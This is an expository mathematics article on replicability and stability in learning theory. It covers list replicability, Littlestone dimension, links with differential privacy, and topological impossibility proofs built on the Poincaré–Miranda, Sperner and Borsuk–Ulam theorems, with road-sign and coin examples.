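Conversely, a list of three gives global stability 1/3, so 0.31 cannot be the best possible value. The best value can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, or zero. Some authors instead measure global stability by the chance that two independent runs agree. For a given algorithm, this can be much lower than the frequency of its most common hypothesis. If that hypothesis appears in 1% of runs, two runs may agree as rarely as once in 10,000 pairs. But the theorem implies that the best attainable value is the same under either definition, because two runs of a learner that keeps to a list of $L$ hypotheses agree at least about $1/L$ of the time.

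### What a seed makes possible

An algorithm that reproduces its result only 1% of the time is of little use to a laboratory. Impagliazzo and colleagues show how to raise a modest rate of agreement as close to certainty as desired when runs share a seed. They use a random cut-off on frequencies, which works much like the random grid.

Suppose two runs with a common seed agree 60% of the time. Then for at least one seed in nine, some hypothesis appears in 55% or more of all runs with that seed. Two teams can share a long list of seeds and a random cut-off between 50% and 55%. Each team runs the algorithm on many fresh batches with each seed in turn, and returns the first hypothesis whose frequency for a seed exceeds the cut-off. The teams' measured frequencies differ slightly, so they return different hypotheses only if the cut-off falls between their two measurements of the same frequency,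 and they can make this as unlikely as they wish by using more data.

Without a shared seed, the teams would have to agree on the cut-off in advance, and with an unlucky data source, a frequency could fall exactly on it. No other method avoids this problem in general, because the 1% limit that Chase and colleagues proved for some classes applies to every algorithm.

### Learning one example at a time

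The condition for a concept class to allow this comes from online learning, where examples arrive one by one. At each turn the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then sees the correct one. An adversary chooses the inputs and labels, restricted only in that some function in the class must fit every example so far. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes the adversary can force the best learner to make.

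Suppose redness comes in eight levels, and the rule with cut-off $i$ labels a sign "stop" if its level is at least $i$, for $i$ from 1 to 8. The adversary starts by asking about level 4. Cut-offs 1 to 4 label it "stop" and cut-offs 5 to 8 label it "other", so the adversary can contradict any prediction and still leave four cut-offs consistent with the answer. Two more questions chosen the same way leave two cut-offs and then one, so the adversary can force three mistakes. A learner who always predicts the majority label of the remaining cut-offs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, and so never makes a fourth. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 3. For $2^d$ cut-offs it is $d$, and if redness can be any real number it is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1 in all these cases.

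A large Littlestone dimension does not force a long list. Chase and colleagues show that a list of two is enough for $2^d$ cut-offs, whatever $d\geq 2$ is. Their learner tries the cut-offs in increasing order and stops at the first whose training loss is below a tolerance. With $t$ cut-offs, the tolerance for cut-off $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\alpha}{2(t-i+1)},$$

which rises slightly at each step. As the cut-off moves up towards the true one, the population loss can only fall. If one cut-off is a borderline case, the next has a loss no greater and a higher tolerance, so with enough data it passes clearly. Sampling noise can therefore decide only between two neighbours. With a constant tolerance, a long run of cut-offs could all be borderline at once, since cut-offs with few signs between them have nearly equal losses.

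This stability requires a lot of data. With eight cut-offs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first two tolerances are 0.00625 and 0.00714, and the sample must be large enough to distinguish losses that close together. The gaps between tolerances narrow further as the number of levels grows.

### Protecting a single record

Differential privacy limits what a published model can reveal about any one person in the training data. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

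$$\Pr[A(S)\in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S')\in E] + \delta$$

for every set $E$ of possible outputs and every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. A typical choice is $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with a far smaller $\delta$. Changing one person's record then raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105, plus $\delta$.

Like uniform stability, differential privacy considers the replacement of a single example in any possible sample, but it restricts the whole distribution of outputs, not only the average loss. Shared-randomness replicability allows the entire sample to change but considers only samples from a common source. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that an outsider can audit replicability efficiently by running the algorithm, whereas coding errors can break differential privacy in ways that black-box tests cannot feasibly detect.

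### Why the notions coincide

Although these requirements differ, a chain of theorems shows that, in the realizable setting, a total concept class is learnable under any one of them exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved in 2019 that any class with a differentially private learner has finite Littlestone dimension. Bun and colleagues proved the converse a year later using global stability. Suppose an online learner that makes at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension, runs on a random sample. If it makes all $d$ mistakes, its final hypothesis must be the true function, because any example on which they differed would cause another mistake. When such runs are common, the learner often outputs the true function, which gives global stability.

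Suppose instead that a typical run contains only $d-1$ mistakes. If two independent runs often return the same hypothesis, that hypothesis is frequent, which is what we need to prove. If they return different hypotheses, we pick an input on which the two disagree, guess its label by tossing a coin, and add this example to the sample of the run that predicted the other label. This forces the $d$-th mistake, and half the time the guess is right and the learner arrives at the true function.

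When typical runs contain still fewer mistakes, the contests form a knockout tournament with up to about $2^d$ coin tosses, all of which must come out right. The global stability is then of order $2^{-2^{O(d)}}$, where $O(d)$ is at most a constant times $d$. If that constant is 1, $d = 5$ gives about one in four billion.

We can build a private algorithm from a globally stable one by running the stable one on many separate batches and counting each hypothesis it returns as a vote. One person's record affects only one batch, so it changes at most one vote, and a little random noise in the counts can hide that change. A known private procedure publishes the hypotheses with many votes, and another uses fresh examples to choose an accurate one among them.

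Shared-randomness replicability is linked to both list replicability and privacy. A team with a list-replicable learner can settle on one hypothesis from the list by applying a shared random cut-off to the hypotheses' frequencies. To get a private learner from a replicable one, the team can run it on many batches with the same seed. A large majority of the runs then produce the same hypothesis, which a private vote can release. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) combines these results in one theorem for total classes and shows that the theorem fails for partial classes.

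*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) also shows how to convert a private algorithm directly into a replicable one. A sufficiently private algorithm has nearly the same output distribution on two fresh samples. Two teams, each with its own sample, go through one shared random sequence of candidate outputs, and each accepts the first that fits its own distribution. Because the distributions are so similar, the teams usually accept the same candidate. The conversion needs roughly the square of the original number of examples and assumes a finite set of possible outputs. It can also be very slow, since the teams may have to search an enormous set. Some tasks are easy to solve privately, but an efficient replicable algorithm for them could be used to break public-key cryptography.

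The road-sign designer's class allows any real cut-off, so it has infinite Littlestone dimension and, by the equivalence, none of these guarantees is possible for it. A random grid over the cut-offs would work for the evenly spread redness in her example. But a grid fine enough for one source is too coarse for another in which every sign lies very close to the true cut-off, and by the theorem, no method can reliably choose the grid width from the data. If her camera records redness in a finite number of levels, however many, a list of two becomes possible again.

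### How long the list can be

The tournament proof bounds the list replicability number of a class with Littlestone dimension $d$ by $2^{2^{O(d)}}$. A later construction by Ghazi, Golowich, Kumar and Manurangsi gives $2^{O(d^2)}$ for any fixed margin of error $\alpha$. *Replicability and stability in learning* states the second bound without the condition on $\alpha$. In *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability*, Chase and colleagues explain that the dependence on $\alpha$ is not easy to remove, so the doubly exponential bound was still the best known for all margins at once. Ignoring constants, $d = 10$ gives $2^{1024}$ for the general bound and $2^{100}$ for a fixed margin. The class of $2^{10}$ cut-offs, which also has dimension 10, needs a list of only two.

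The bounds in the equivalence with privacy are just as loose. According to *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), the lower bound on the number of examples for private learning grows only with $\log^* d$, the number of times one must take the logarithm of $d$ to get down to 1, which is 4 for $d = 65{,}536$. The upper bound at the time was exponential in $d$, but Bun and colleagues later found an error in its proof and replaced it with a doubly exponential bound. They regard the equivalence as mainly of theoretical interest and warn against using it as a practical conversion.

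### A theorem from logic

Logicians studied this dividing line long before anyone connected it with privacy. Model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, examines the structures that satisfy a given set of axioms. A formula such as "the point $x$ lies on the line $y$" defines a concept class, with one concept for each choice of $y$. Saharon Shelah called a formula unstable if it can arrange arbitrarily long sequences in order, as "$x$ is at least $y$" does for numbers. His unstable formula theorem connects this property with an infinite tree-like rank, which is the same as the Littlestone dimension. In learning terms, a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains threshold patterns of every finite length. The 2019 theorem about privacy relies on this equivalence to reduce a question about all classes to one about thresholds.

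The logical view also helps to identify suitable classes. For example, a learner trying to predict which points lie on an unknown line can guess "not on the line" until two points have turned out to lie on it, and will make at most two mistakes in a space of any dimension. More generally, Bun and colleagues note that polynomial equations of bounded degree define classes with finite Littlestone dimension. Formulas in any theory that model theorists call stable do too. Inequalities can express order, so the classes they define, such as half-planes, may have infinite Littlestone dimension even when their VC dimension is finite.

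In *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms*, Malliaris and Moran (2022) develop an algorithmic counterpart of Shelah's theorem, in which properties such as private learnability and global stability characterize the stable classes. They also note a weakness of global stability, which is that the hypothesis a learner outputs frequently must be accurate to within $\alpha$ but need not be exactly correct. This is part of their motivation for another model of learning, called probably eventually correct.

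### How many random bits agreement needs

If a deterministic algorithm cannot always agree with itself, how much randomness must two teams share? Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, answer this almost exactly. Let $\eta$ be the best global stability that any algorithm achieves on a task. The number of shared random bits needed for two runs to agree more than half the time lies between $\log_2(1/\eta)$ and $\log_2(1/\eta)+1$. To bring disagreement down to a fraction $\nu$, at most

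$$\left\lceil \log_2(1/\eta) + \log_2(1/\nu) \right\rceil$$

bits are enough.

For the class of $2^d$ cut-offs, where $\eta = 1/2$, the formula gives 8 bits for 99% agreement. The random cut-off on frequencies shows why 8 bits are enough. At most two hypotheses can appear in more than a third of the runs, and at least one appears in nearly half. Suppose the teams choose at random from 200 frequency cut-offs, evenly spaced between one third and one half. If they measure frequencies precisely enough, each of the two hypotheses can make them disagree at only one cut-off. The choice therefore fails at most 1% of the time, and 8 bits can specify it. When it succeeds, both teams see the same hypotheses above the cut-off and return the first in an agreed order.

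Conversely, a seed of $\ell$ bits has only $2^\ell$ possible values, so two teams that draw their seeds separately get the same one with probability $2^{-\ell}$. An algorithm that needs few shared bits must therefore have a fair amount of global stability without them. Hopkins and Moran prove a similar but less exact relation for differential privacy, where the number of bits also grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

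Their result matters most for agnostic learning, where no single list size works for every margin $\alpha$ unless the class is finite. Hopkins and Moran let the list grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. For a class with Littlestone dimension $d$ and VC dimension $v$, the number of shared bits is at most a polynomial in $d$ plus a term of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$. Halving the margin therefore adds on the order of $v$ bits to this bound. Their bound on the number of examples grows much faster with $d$, exponentially in a polynomial of $d$. If $d$ is infinite, no finite number of bits is enough for a replicable learner that beats random guessing on every data source.

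## How a fixed-point theorem proves that some learning must be unstable

For some concept classes, every learning algorithm has a data source on which it returns no single accurate hypothesis in more than 1% of its runs. To cover every algorithm at once, Chase and colleagues use only the facts that the learner is accurate and that its output probabilities change gradually as the data source changes. They then apply a theorem from topology to show that, on some source, the learner's output is split among many hypotheses.

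### A chain of coins

In one dimension, the intermediate value theorem already gave such a limit for cut-off rules. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) presents an even simpler argument, which moves in small steps, for a single coin. Suppose a laboratory estimates a coin's probability of heads to within 0.05 from 1,000 tosses, and for every coin it reports one particular value in at least two thirds of its runs. In a row of coins whose probabilities of heads rise from 0.4 to 0.6 in steps of 0.0001, the probability of any given report differs between neighbouring coins by at most $1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1$. The first coin's usual report therefore comes up at least 56% of the time for the second coin. Two different reports cannot both come up more than half the time, so the two coins share the same usual report. After 2,000 such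 steps, the last coin must have the same usual report as the first. No number lies within 0.05 of both 0.4 and 0.6, so no such laboratory can exist.

Smaller steps give the same contradiction for any rate above one half. The usual report has to change at some point on the line, and near that point no report has a clear majority, as with the fair coin on the boundary of the fixed grid.

### Colouring the data sources

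To use more dimensions, Chase and colleagues picture all the realizable data sources as points in a space, where two sources are close if they give nearly the same probability to every event. They then colour each source $D$ with the hypothesis that the learner returns most often on it:

$$h_D = \arg\max_h \Pr_{S\sim D^n}[A(S)=h].$$

If a learner nearly always returns a hypothesis from a short list, only a few colours appear in any small region. Suppose each source has a list of three hypotheses, and a learner given 1,000 examples returns one of them 99% of the time. Take a source $D$ and a neighbour at a distance of at most 0.0001. Moving to the neighbour changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.1, so on the neighbour's data the learner still returns one of $D$'s three hypotheses in at least 89% of runs. The most common of the three appears in at least 29% of runs, while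 all hypotheses outside the list together account for at most 11%, so the neighbour's colour is one of $D$'s three. The same reasoning works for a list of $L$ hypotheses whenever the failure rate and the change in probability add up to less than $1/(L+1)$.

For finite classes, Chase and colleagues also prove the converse, so whether a stable algorithm exists is equivalent to a question about how one can colour a shape. Suppose that for every margin $\varepsilon$ there is a colouring in which each colour has loss at most $\varepsilon$ on its own sources, and in which every neighbourhood of some fixed size contains at most $L$ colours. A learner can treat its sample as a data source, giving each labelled input a probability equal to its share of the sample, and return the colour of that source. With enough data the sample is close to the true source, so the learner almost always returns one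 of the $L$ or fewer colours nearby. With infinitely many inputs, no sample size guarantees this closeness for every source.

### Two inputs

Suppose again that signs come in only two designs, faded and bright. Cut-off rules can never label faded signs "stop" and bright signs "other". If the class allows this too, it contains all four labellings. A realizable source is then a point $(u,v)$, where $|u|$ is the share of faded signs and $|v|$ the share of bright ones. A positive coordinate means that the source labels the design "stop", and a negative one means "other". The shares add up to 1, so

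$$|u|+|v|=1,$$

which is the equation of a diamond. At each corner the source yields only one design with one label. As Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simplicial covering dimension of extremal concept classes*, each side consists of the sources on which one particular hypothesis has zero loss. The upper right side, for example, belongs to "every sign is a stop sign".

Suppose the learner's most common output must have a loss of at most 0.1. On the upper left side, the source labels faded signs "other", so the hypothesis "every sign is a stop sign" is accurate enough only where faded signs make up at most a tenth of the data. The same limit applies to bright signs on the lower right side, and on the lower left side the hypothesis is always wrong. The colour for this hypothesis can therefore cover its own side and at most a tenth of each adjacent side. The same is true of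 the other three colours, so a walk around the diamond passes through all four and crosses at least four borders. On a border, two hypotheses tie for the most common output, so neither can appear in more than half of the runs.

Cut-off rules fit only three of the four sides, and those three form an open path. Adding the fourth side closes the loop and raises the number of borders from two to four, but two colours at a time are still enough.

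### Three inputs

A third design, say striped, adds a third axis and turns the diamond into the surface of an octahedron. The octahedron has six corners, one for each combination of design and label, and eight triangular faces, one for each labelling. Again, a colour can spread only a little way beyond its own face.

Every colouring that meets the accuracy requirement has a place where at least three colours meet. Painting the surface in horizontal rings, like zones of latitude on a globe, would let no more than two colours meet anywhere, but it would break the accuracy requirement. The ring at the equator would contain pairs of opposite points, where the designs have the same shares but opposite labels, so no hypothesis is accurate at both.

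A learner that gives each face the colour of that face's hypothesis does worse, because four colours meet at every corner. Near the corner where all signs are faded and labelled "stop", for example, a few bright and striped signs determine which of four labellings the learner returns. A better learner shifts the borders so that at most three colours meet at any point, as a bricklayer staggers bricks so that four corners never meet.

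### Finding the hard source

The proof that three colours must meet, and its extension to any number of inputs, uses the Poincaré–Miranda theorem. Let $g_1,\dots,g_k$ be continuous functions on the cube $[-1,1]^k$. Suppose that each $g_j$ is at most zero wherever $t_j=-1$ and at least zero wherever $t_j=1$. Then there is a point $t^*$ in the cube at which

$$g_1(t^*)=g_2(t^*)=\dots=g_k(t^*)=0.$$

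For $k=1$ this is the intermediate value theorem. For $k=2$, the zeros of $g_1$ form a barrier between the left and right sides of a square, the zeros of $g_2$ form a barrier between the bottom and the top, and the two barriers have to cross.

According to Chase and colleagues, Poincaré conjectured the theorem in 1883, and Miranda proved it in 1940 and showed that it is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The Poincaré–Miranda theorem follows by applying this to the map that sends each point $t$ to $t-g(t)$ and pushes any coordinate that leaves the cube back to the nearest face. At an unmoved point, a coordinate that was pushed back to a face must have started on that face, and it could have left the cube from there only if $g_j$ had the wrong sign. So no coordinate was pushed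 back, which means that $t=t-g(t)$ and all the functions are zero at that point.

To apply the theorem to the class of all labellings of $d$ inputs $x_0,\dots,x_{d-1}$, Chase and colleagues set $k=d-1$ and turn each point $t$ of the cube into a data source $D_t$. For $j$ from 1 to $k$, input $x_j$ appears with probability $|t_j|/k$, labelled $+$ if $t_j$ is positive and $-$ if it is negative. The remaining probability goes to $x_0$, which is always labelled $+$. The label of $x_j$ flips only when $t_j$ passes through zero, where $x_j$ has probability zero, so $D_t$ changes continuously with $t$. It is always realizable because the class contains every labelling.

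The next step sorts all hypotheses into $d$ groups by the first of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ that they label $-$. Group $F_j$ contains those whose first minus is at $x_j$, and $F_0$ contains those with no minus among these inputs. Let $p_j(t)$ be the probability that the learner, trained on data from $D_t$, returns a hypothesis in $F_j$. Apart from a tiny correction that absorbs rare errors, the functions are

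$$g_j(t)=p_0(t)-p_j(t).$$

When $t_j=-1$, a fraction $1/k$ of the data consists of $x_j$ with the label $-$. Every hypothesis in $F_0$ gets these examples wrong, so a learner with loss below $1/k$ almost never returns a hypothesis from $F_0$. Thus $p_0$ is practically zero and $g_j$ cannot be positive. When $t_j=1$, the hypotheses in $F_j$ are the ones that get $x_j$ wrong, so $p_j$ is practically zero and $g_j$ cannot be negative. The theorem then gives a source on which all $d$ groups are practically equally likely. Their probabilities add up to 1, so each is about $1/d$, and no single hypothesis can appear more often than its group.

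Global stability requires only the frequent hypothesis to be accurate, so the learner's other outputs might break the conditions on the faces of the cube. Chase and colleagues therefore modify the learner to return a hypothesis that fits the sample well whenever its original output fits badly. This rarely affects the frequent hypothesis, so the learner loses almost no stability.

### An algorithm with a list of $d$

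Chase and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no more than $d$ answers. It draws a random cut-off $\kappa$ between 0 and $\varepsilon/(2d)$. It copies the observed label for each input that makes up at least $\kappa$ of the sample, and labels all rarer inputs $+$. The rarer inputs make up less than $\varepsilon/2$ of the sample in total, so the loss stays small.

Suppose we rank the inputs from most to least frequent in the data source. If the algorithm copies labels down to some rank and no further, it can return only $d$ different hypotheses: one that copies the first label, one that copies the first two, and so on.

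The cut-off must be random because a fixed one can fail when several inputs are equally rare. Suppose 98% of signs are faded, 1% are striped and 1% are bright, all labelled "other", and that the default label is "stop". With a fixed cut-off of 1%, each rare design reaches it in about half of runs, almost independently of the other, so four hypotheses appear about equally often. For $\varepsilon=0.12$, the algorithm instead draws its cut-off between 0 and 2%. With a million examples, the sample shares of the two rare designs typically differ by about 0.01 percentage points, so the cut-off falls between them in about 0.6% of runs. In the other runs, the algorithm copies both labels or neither. Each run draws its own cut-off, so the runs need no shared seed.

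In this example, the algorithm is as unstable as the theorem requires on a source where striped signs make up 1.33% of the data and bright ones 0.67%. The cut-off then lies below both shares in a third of runs, between them in another third and above both in the rest, so the algorithm returns three different hypotheses equally often.

### Why repetition does not help

For the class of all labellings of $d$ inputs, the list replicability number is therefore exactly $d$, and the global stability parameter is $1/d$. With 100 inputs, the stability parameter is 1%, and neither more data nor a better learning algorithm can raise it.

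Without a shared seed, a team cannot guarantee a high rate of agreement on every source by running the algorithm many times and returning the most frequent answer. This vote helps when one answer is much more frequent than the others, but on the hard source no answer is. Even if the vote did produce a clear winner there, the combined procedure would still be an accurate learner, so some other source would be hard for it.

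The limit also holds for every class with VC dimension $d$. Functions in such a class can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way, and the proof works with data drawn only from those inputs. The list replicability number is therefore at least the VC dimension.

Chase and colleagues use the same method to show that a learner may need a much longer list if it can only choose hypotheses from its own class. Suppose exactly one of 100 machine parts is faulty, and each concept in the class corresponds to one part being faulty. A learner that may also answer "none" can keep to a list of two. A learner that has to name a part needs a list of 99, because even when the data contain only working parts, it must name one it has not seen.

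### Sperner's lemma and several coins

Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, credit Chase's group and Dixon's group with independently introducing list replicability. Dixon and colleagues studied estimating the biases of $d$ coins at once and based their impossibility proof on Sperner's lemma. In its simplest form, the lemma concerns a triangle cut into smaller triangles, with every corner given one of three colours. If the large triangle's corners all have different colours, and the points along each of its sides use only the colours of that side's two ends, then some small triangle has all three colours.

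Sperner found the lemma as a tool for a simple proof of Brouwer's theorem, according to *Sperner's colorings and optimal partitioning of the simplex* (2016). As the triangles get finer, the lemma becomes a statement about regions that must all meet at one point. *Geometry of Rounding* (2022) credits Kuhn with the first version for cubes. In the version Dixon and colleagues use, if every colour in a $d$-dimensional cube spans less than the cube's full width, then some point has at least $d+1$ colours arbitrarily close to it.

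The possible heads probabilities of $d$ coins form such a cube. We can colour each point by the learner's most frequent report there. If reports must be accurate to within some margin below one half, no colour can span the full width. If, for two coins, the learner gave one of only two reports in at least three quarters of its runs at each point, its most frequent report would have a probability of at least 0.375 everywhere. But three colours meet near some point, where each of the three reports would have a probability of almost 0.375. These probabilities would sum to more than 1, which is impossible.

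A list of $d+1$ reports is enough. Rounding to an ordinary grid can produce $2^d$ different reports near a grid corner, or 1,024 for ten coins. Dixon and colleagues reduce the 1,024 to 11 by rounding to staggered cells. However, each estimate must then be accurate to within $\varepsilon/(2d)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so their method needs on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ tosses in total.

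Chen and colleagues reduce the total number of tosses to the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, by adding the same random shift to every coordinate before rounding. The shift moves the estimates along a diagonal line, which passes through at most $d+1$ cells. They also use a version of Sperner's lemma that counts the colours within a given distance of a point to prove that no method with a list of $d+1$ answers can do substantially better. A learner with too little data can't change its most frequent answer that many times in so small a region. If replicability isn't required, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ tosses are enough, so the short list multiplies the number of tosses by roughly $d$.

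### Worst cases and identical answers

These theorems prove that every learner has a hard source, though different learners have different ones. They do not show how often a learner fails on ordinary data. If the three sign designs are equally common, the random cut-off algorithm returns the same hypothesis in almost every run. Sources in which each design has a share above 2% make up about 88% of the octahedron's surface, and with enough data the algorithm is almost perfectly stable on all of them. This percentage does not predict how often instability occurs in practice, because nobody knows how real data sources are distributed over the surface.

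But a hard source can look ordinary. Dixon and colleagues prove that rules with one cut-off for each of $d$ measurements need a list of $d+1$ even when the inputs are evenly spread. For $d=1$ this is the original road-sign task. If the designer rounds her estimated cut-off to the nearest whole number, a true cut-off of 6 gives a stable answer, but with a true cut-off of 6.5 her answer can switch between 6 and 7 from sample to sample, the same problem the fair coin caused for the fixed grid.

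The requirement of identical outputs is also much stricter than most applications need. In the realizable setting, two hypotheses that each have a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of fresh examples. For 100 inputs the proof assumes a loss below $1/99$, so two accurate outputs agree on roughly 98% of fresh examples or more, even if two runs almost never return the same hypothesis. Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on which examples it affects. In the example with three designs, it affects only the rare designs. If one of them is a temporary stop sign used at roadworks, two equally accurate programs may treat every such sign differently.

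The theorem also applies only to sufficiently accurate learners. If a learner for 100 inputs is allowed a loss of 2%, it can return hypotheses in $F_0$ even when $t_j=-1$, so the conditions on the faces of the cube no longer follow. Proving limits on the stability of such learners requires a different topological tool, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem.

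## Sphere coverings, topological dimension and exact list sizes

The Poincaré–Miranda argument does not cover learners that err on 10% or even 49% of fresh examples, so such a learner might need only a much shorter list. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem closes most of that gap, and a June 2026 refinement closes the rest.

The theorem is about spheres. The $d$-sphere $\mathbb{S}^d$ consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin in $d+1$ dimensions, so $\mathbb{S}^1$ is a circle and $\mathbb{S}^2$ is the surface of a ball. Every point $x$ has an opposite point $-x$. For every continuous map $f:\mathbb{S}^d\to\mathbb{R}^d$, some pair of opposite points has the same image:

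$$f(x)=f(-x).$$

For example, if temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the earth's surface, at any moment some pair of opposite points has the same temperature and pressure. On a circle, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem, because the difference $f(x)-f(-x)$ changes sign as $x$ moves halfway round and so must be zero somewhere.

### Learners barely better than guessing

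For the class of all labellings of $d$ inputs, the realizable data sources form a sphere with flat faces, which is a diamond for two inputs and an octahedron for three. The opposite of a source yields the same inputs equally often but with every label reversed. A hypothesis is right on one source exactly where it is wrong on the other, so its two losses add up to 1 and cannot both be below one half.

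Now assign to each hypothesis the region of sources on which it has a loss below one half and the learner returns it with noticeable probability. These regions are open sets that together cover the sphere, and none contains two opposite points. Lyusternik and Shnirel'man proved in 1930 that covering the $d$-sphere with such sets takes at least $d+2$ of them. That alone does not limit stability, since the sets might barely overlap. Chase and colleagues therefore prove a local version: in any finite cover of this kind, some point lies in at least

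$$\left\lceil \frac{d+3}{2}\right\rceil$$

of the sets, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Their proof uses the cover to map each point to a list of numbers, which measure how deep the point lies inside each set, with 0 for the sets it is not in, and are rescaled to add up to 1. If no point lies in more than $\ell$ sets, at most $\ell$ of the numbers are non-zero. Two such numbers trace out a line segment and three trace out a triangle, so the image of the whole sphere has dimension at most $\ell-1$. Opposite points have different images, because any set that contains $x$ leaves out $-x$. Jaworowski's generalization of Borsuk–Ulam rules out such a map whenever $2(\ell-1)\leq d$, so $2(\ell-1)\geq d+1$, which is the stated bound. The factor of 2 arises because a shape assembled from $m$-dimensional pieces may need $2m+1$ dimensions to avoid crossing itself. For example, a network of one-dimensional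 wires may need three.

The sources for $d$ inputs form a sphere of dimension $d-1$, so for some source the list must contain at least $\lceil d/2\rceil+1$ hypotheses. With 100 inputs, even a learner that errs 49% of the time needs a list of at least 51 hypotheses.

### Few mistakes but a long list

The same covering theorem shows how long a list a finite class can need. Chase and colleagues prove that a list of length $1+\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ is enough for any class of $m$ functions, and that some classes need one that long at every error below one half. One such class consists of $m$ functions that answer yes or no to every question, where one function is always right and the questions produce every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement among the functions.

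The learner that achieves this returns the majority vote of all $m$ experts if that vote fits the sample almost perfectly. Otherwise it returns any expert that makes no mistakes on the sample. In that case the majority must be wrong on some question that comes up reasonably often, and at most half of the experts answer that question correctly. The list therefore consists of the majority vote and at most $m/2$ experts.

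To show that no learner does better, Chase and colleagues build a sphere of sources. For each group of experts that is neither empty nor the full set, they define a source with two equally likely questions. The group answers yes to the first and no to the second, both correctly, and the remaining experts give the opposite answers. Everyone in the group is therefore always right, and everyone else is always wrong. With three experts, the six groups form a ring in the order 1, 12, 2, 23, 3, 13, and one expert is still always right on any mixture of two neighbouring sources. With $m$ experts, the mixtures form a sphere of dimension $m-2$, on which exchanging each group for its complement corresponds to moving to the opposite point. The covering theorem then gives $1+\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ competing hypotheses.

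The classes of 1,024 experts and 1,024 cut-offs both have Littlestone dimension 10, but the shortest possible list has 513 hypotheses for the experts and two for the cut-offs. For total classes, the Littlestone dimension determines whether a finite list exists but does not predict its length well. In the worst case the length exceeds $2^{d-1}$ for Littlestone dimension $d$, so an upper bound that is exponential in a polynomial of $d$, like the one for fixed error, cannot be improved to one that is polynomial in $d$.

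### When no rule fits perfectly

In agnostic learning, the learner's loss only has to come close to the lowest loss in the class. Chase and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a single list length can work for every margin of error only if the class is finite. Finite classes are trivial because the list can contain every function in the class. The same limit applies to global stability, by the reciprocal theorem. It does not carry over to differential privacy, since any class that is privately learnable in the realizable setting is also privately learnable in the agnostic one.

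Cut-off rules illustrate the proof. We also allow the reversed rules ("stop if the redness is at most $c$"), which at most doubles the list, and suppose that some agnostic learner has a list of 50 for this larger class. We then choose 100 levels of redness and label them in any way, even alternately "stop" and "other". No single rule fits alternating labels, but a majority vote among 99 rules does, with one rule for each place where the label changes. The vote is correct by 50 to 49 at every level, so the 99 rules are right 50/99 of the time on average, whatever the probabilities of the levels. At least one of them therefore has a loss of at most 49/99, or about 0.495. Other labellings need at most 99 rules.

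If the learner must come within 0.004 of the best rule, its listed hypotheses have a loss below one half on every source over these 100 levels, however the levels are labelled. Those sources form a complete sphere of dimension 99. By the covering theorem, at least one of them has 51 candidate hypotheses, but the list can hold only 50. The same argument rules out longer lists, using more levels and a smaller margin. For other infinite classes, the vote comes from linear algebra. For any $n$, such a class contains $n$ functions whose labels on some $n$ inputs are linearly independent, and weighted votes among these functions and their reversals can reproduce every labelling of those inputs.

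Chase and colleagues propose two weaker requirements. The first lets the list grow as the permitted excess loss shrinks, an approach Hopkins and Moran later took. The second sets a ceiling on the best loss in the class, say 3%, and lets the list size depend on that ceiling but not on the permitted excess. The impossibility proof does not rule out the second requirement, because that proof uses sources for which even the best rule errs almost half the time. They leave open which classes satisfy either requirement.

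### Hemispheres

For the class of all labellings, there was a gap between the lower bound of 51 for weak learners and the list of 100 that the random cut-off algorithm needs. Very accurate learners cannot use a shorter list than that algorithm. The bound in the covering theorem cannot be improved, because Chase and colleagues construct covers in which no set contains two opposite points and no point lies in more than $\lceil (d+3)/2\rceil$ sets. But *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the regions that come from a learner have a more restricted shape than the theorem assumes.

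Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and the source as a vector $t$ of signed shares, one for each input $x_i$, as on the diamond. The loss of a hypothesis $h$ is then

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\sum_i h(x_i)\,t_i\Bigr).$$

It is below one half exactly when the sum is positive, that is, when $t$ lies on one side of a plane through the centre. So the region of $h$ fits inside an open hemisphere. This is a stronger condition than having no opposite points. For example, three small patches spaced evenly round the equator of a globe contain no opposite points, but no hemisphere contains all three.

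The new theorem states that if finitely many open sets cover $\mathbb{S}^d$ and each lies in an open hemisphere, then some $d+1$ of them share a point. Let the sets be $A_1,\dots,A_m$, and let $u_i$ be the pole of the hemisphere around $A_i$, so that every point of $A_i$ is less than 90° from $u_i$. Choose continuous weights $f_i(x)\geq 0$ that add up to 1 at every point, with $f_i$ equal to zero outside $A_i$, and blend the poles:

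$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m f_i(x)\,u_i.$$

Only sets that contain $x$ contribute to the blend. Their poles all lie less than 90° from $x$, so $g(x)$ is nonzero and also lies less than 90° from $x$. Rescaling $g(x)$ to length 1 gives a point $q(x)$ on the sphere.

Blondal and colleagues next show that $q$ reaches every point of the sphere. Suppose it missed a point $p$. The rest of the sphere can be mapped continuously and one-to-one onto $\mathbb{R}^d$, so Borsuk–Ulam would give opposite points $w$ and $-w$ with $q(w)=q(-w)$. This shared value would have to be less than 90° from both $w$ and $-w$, which is impossible.

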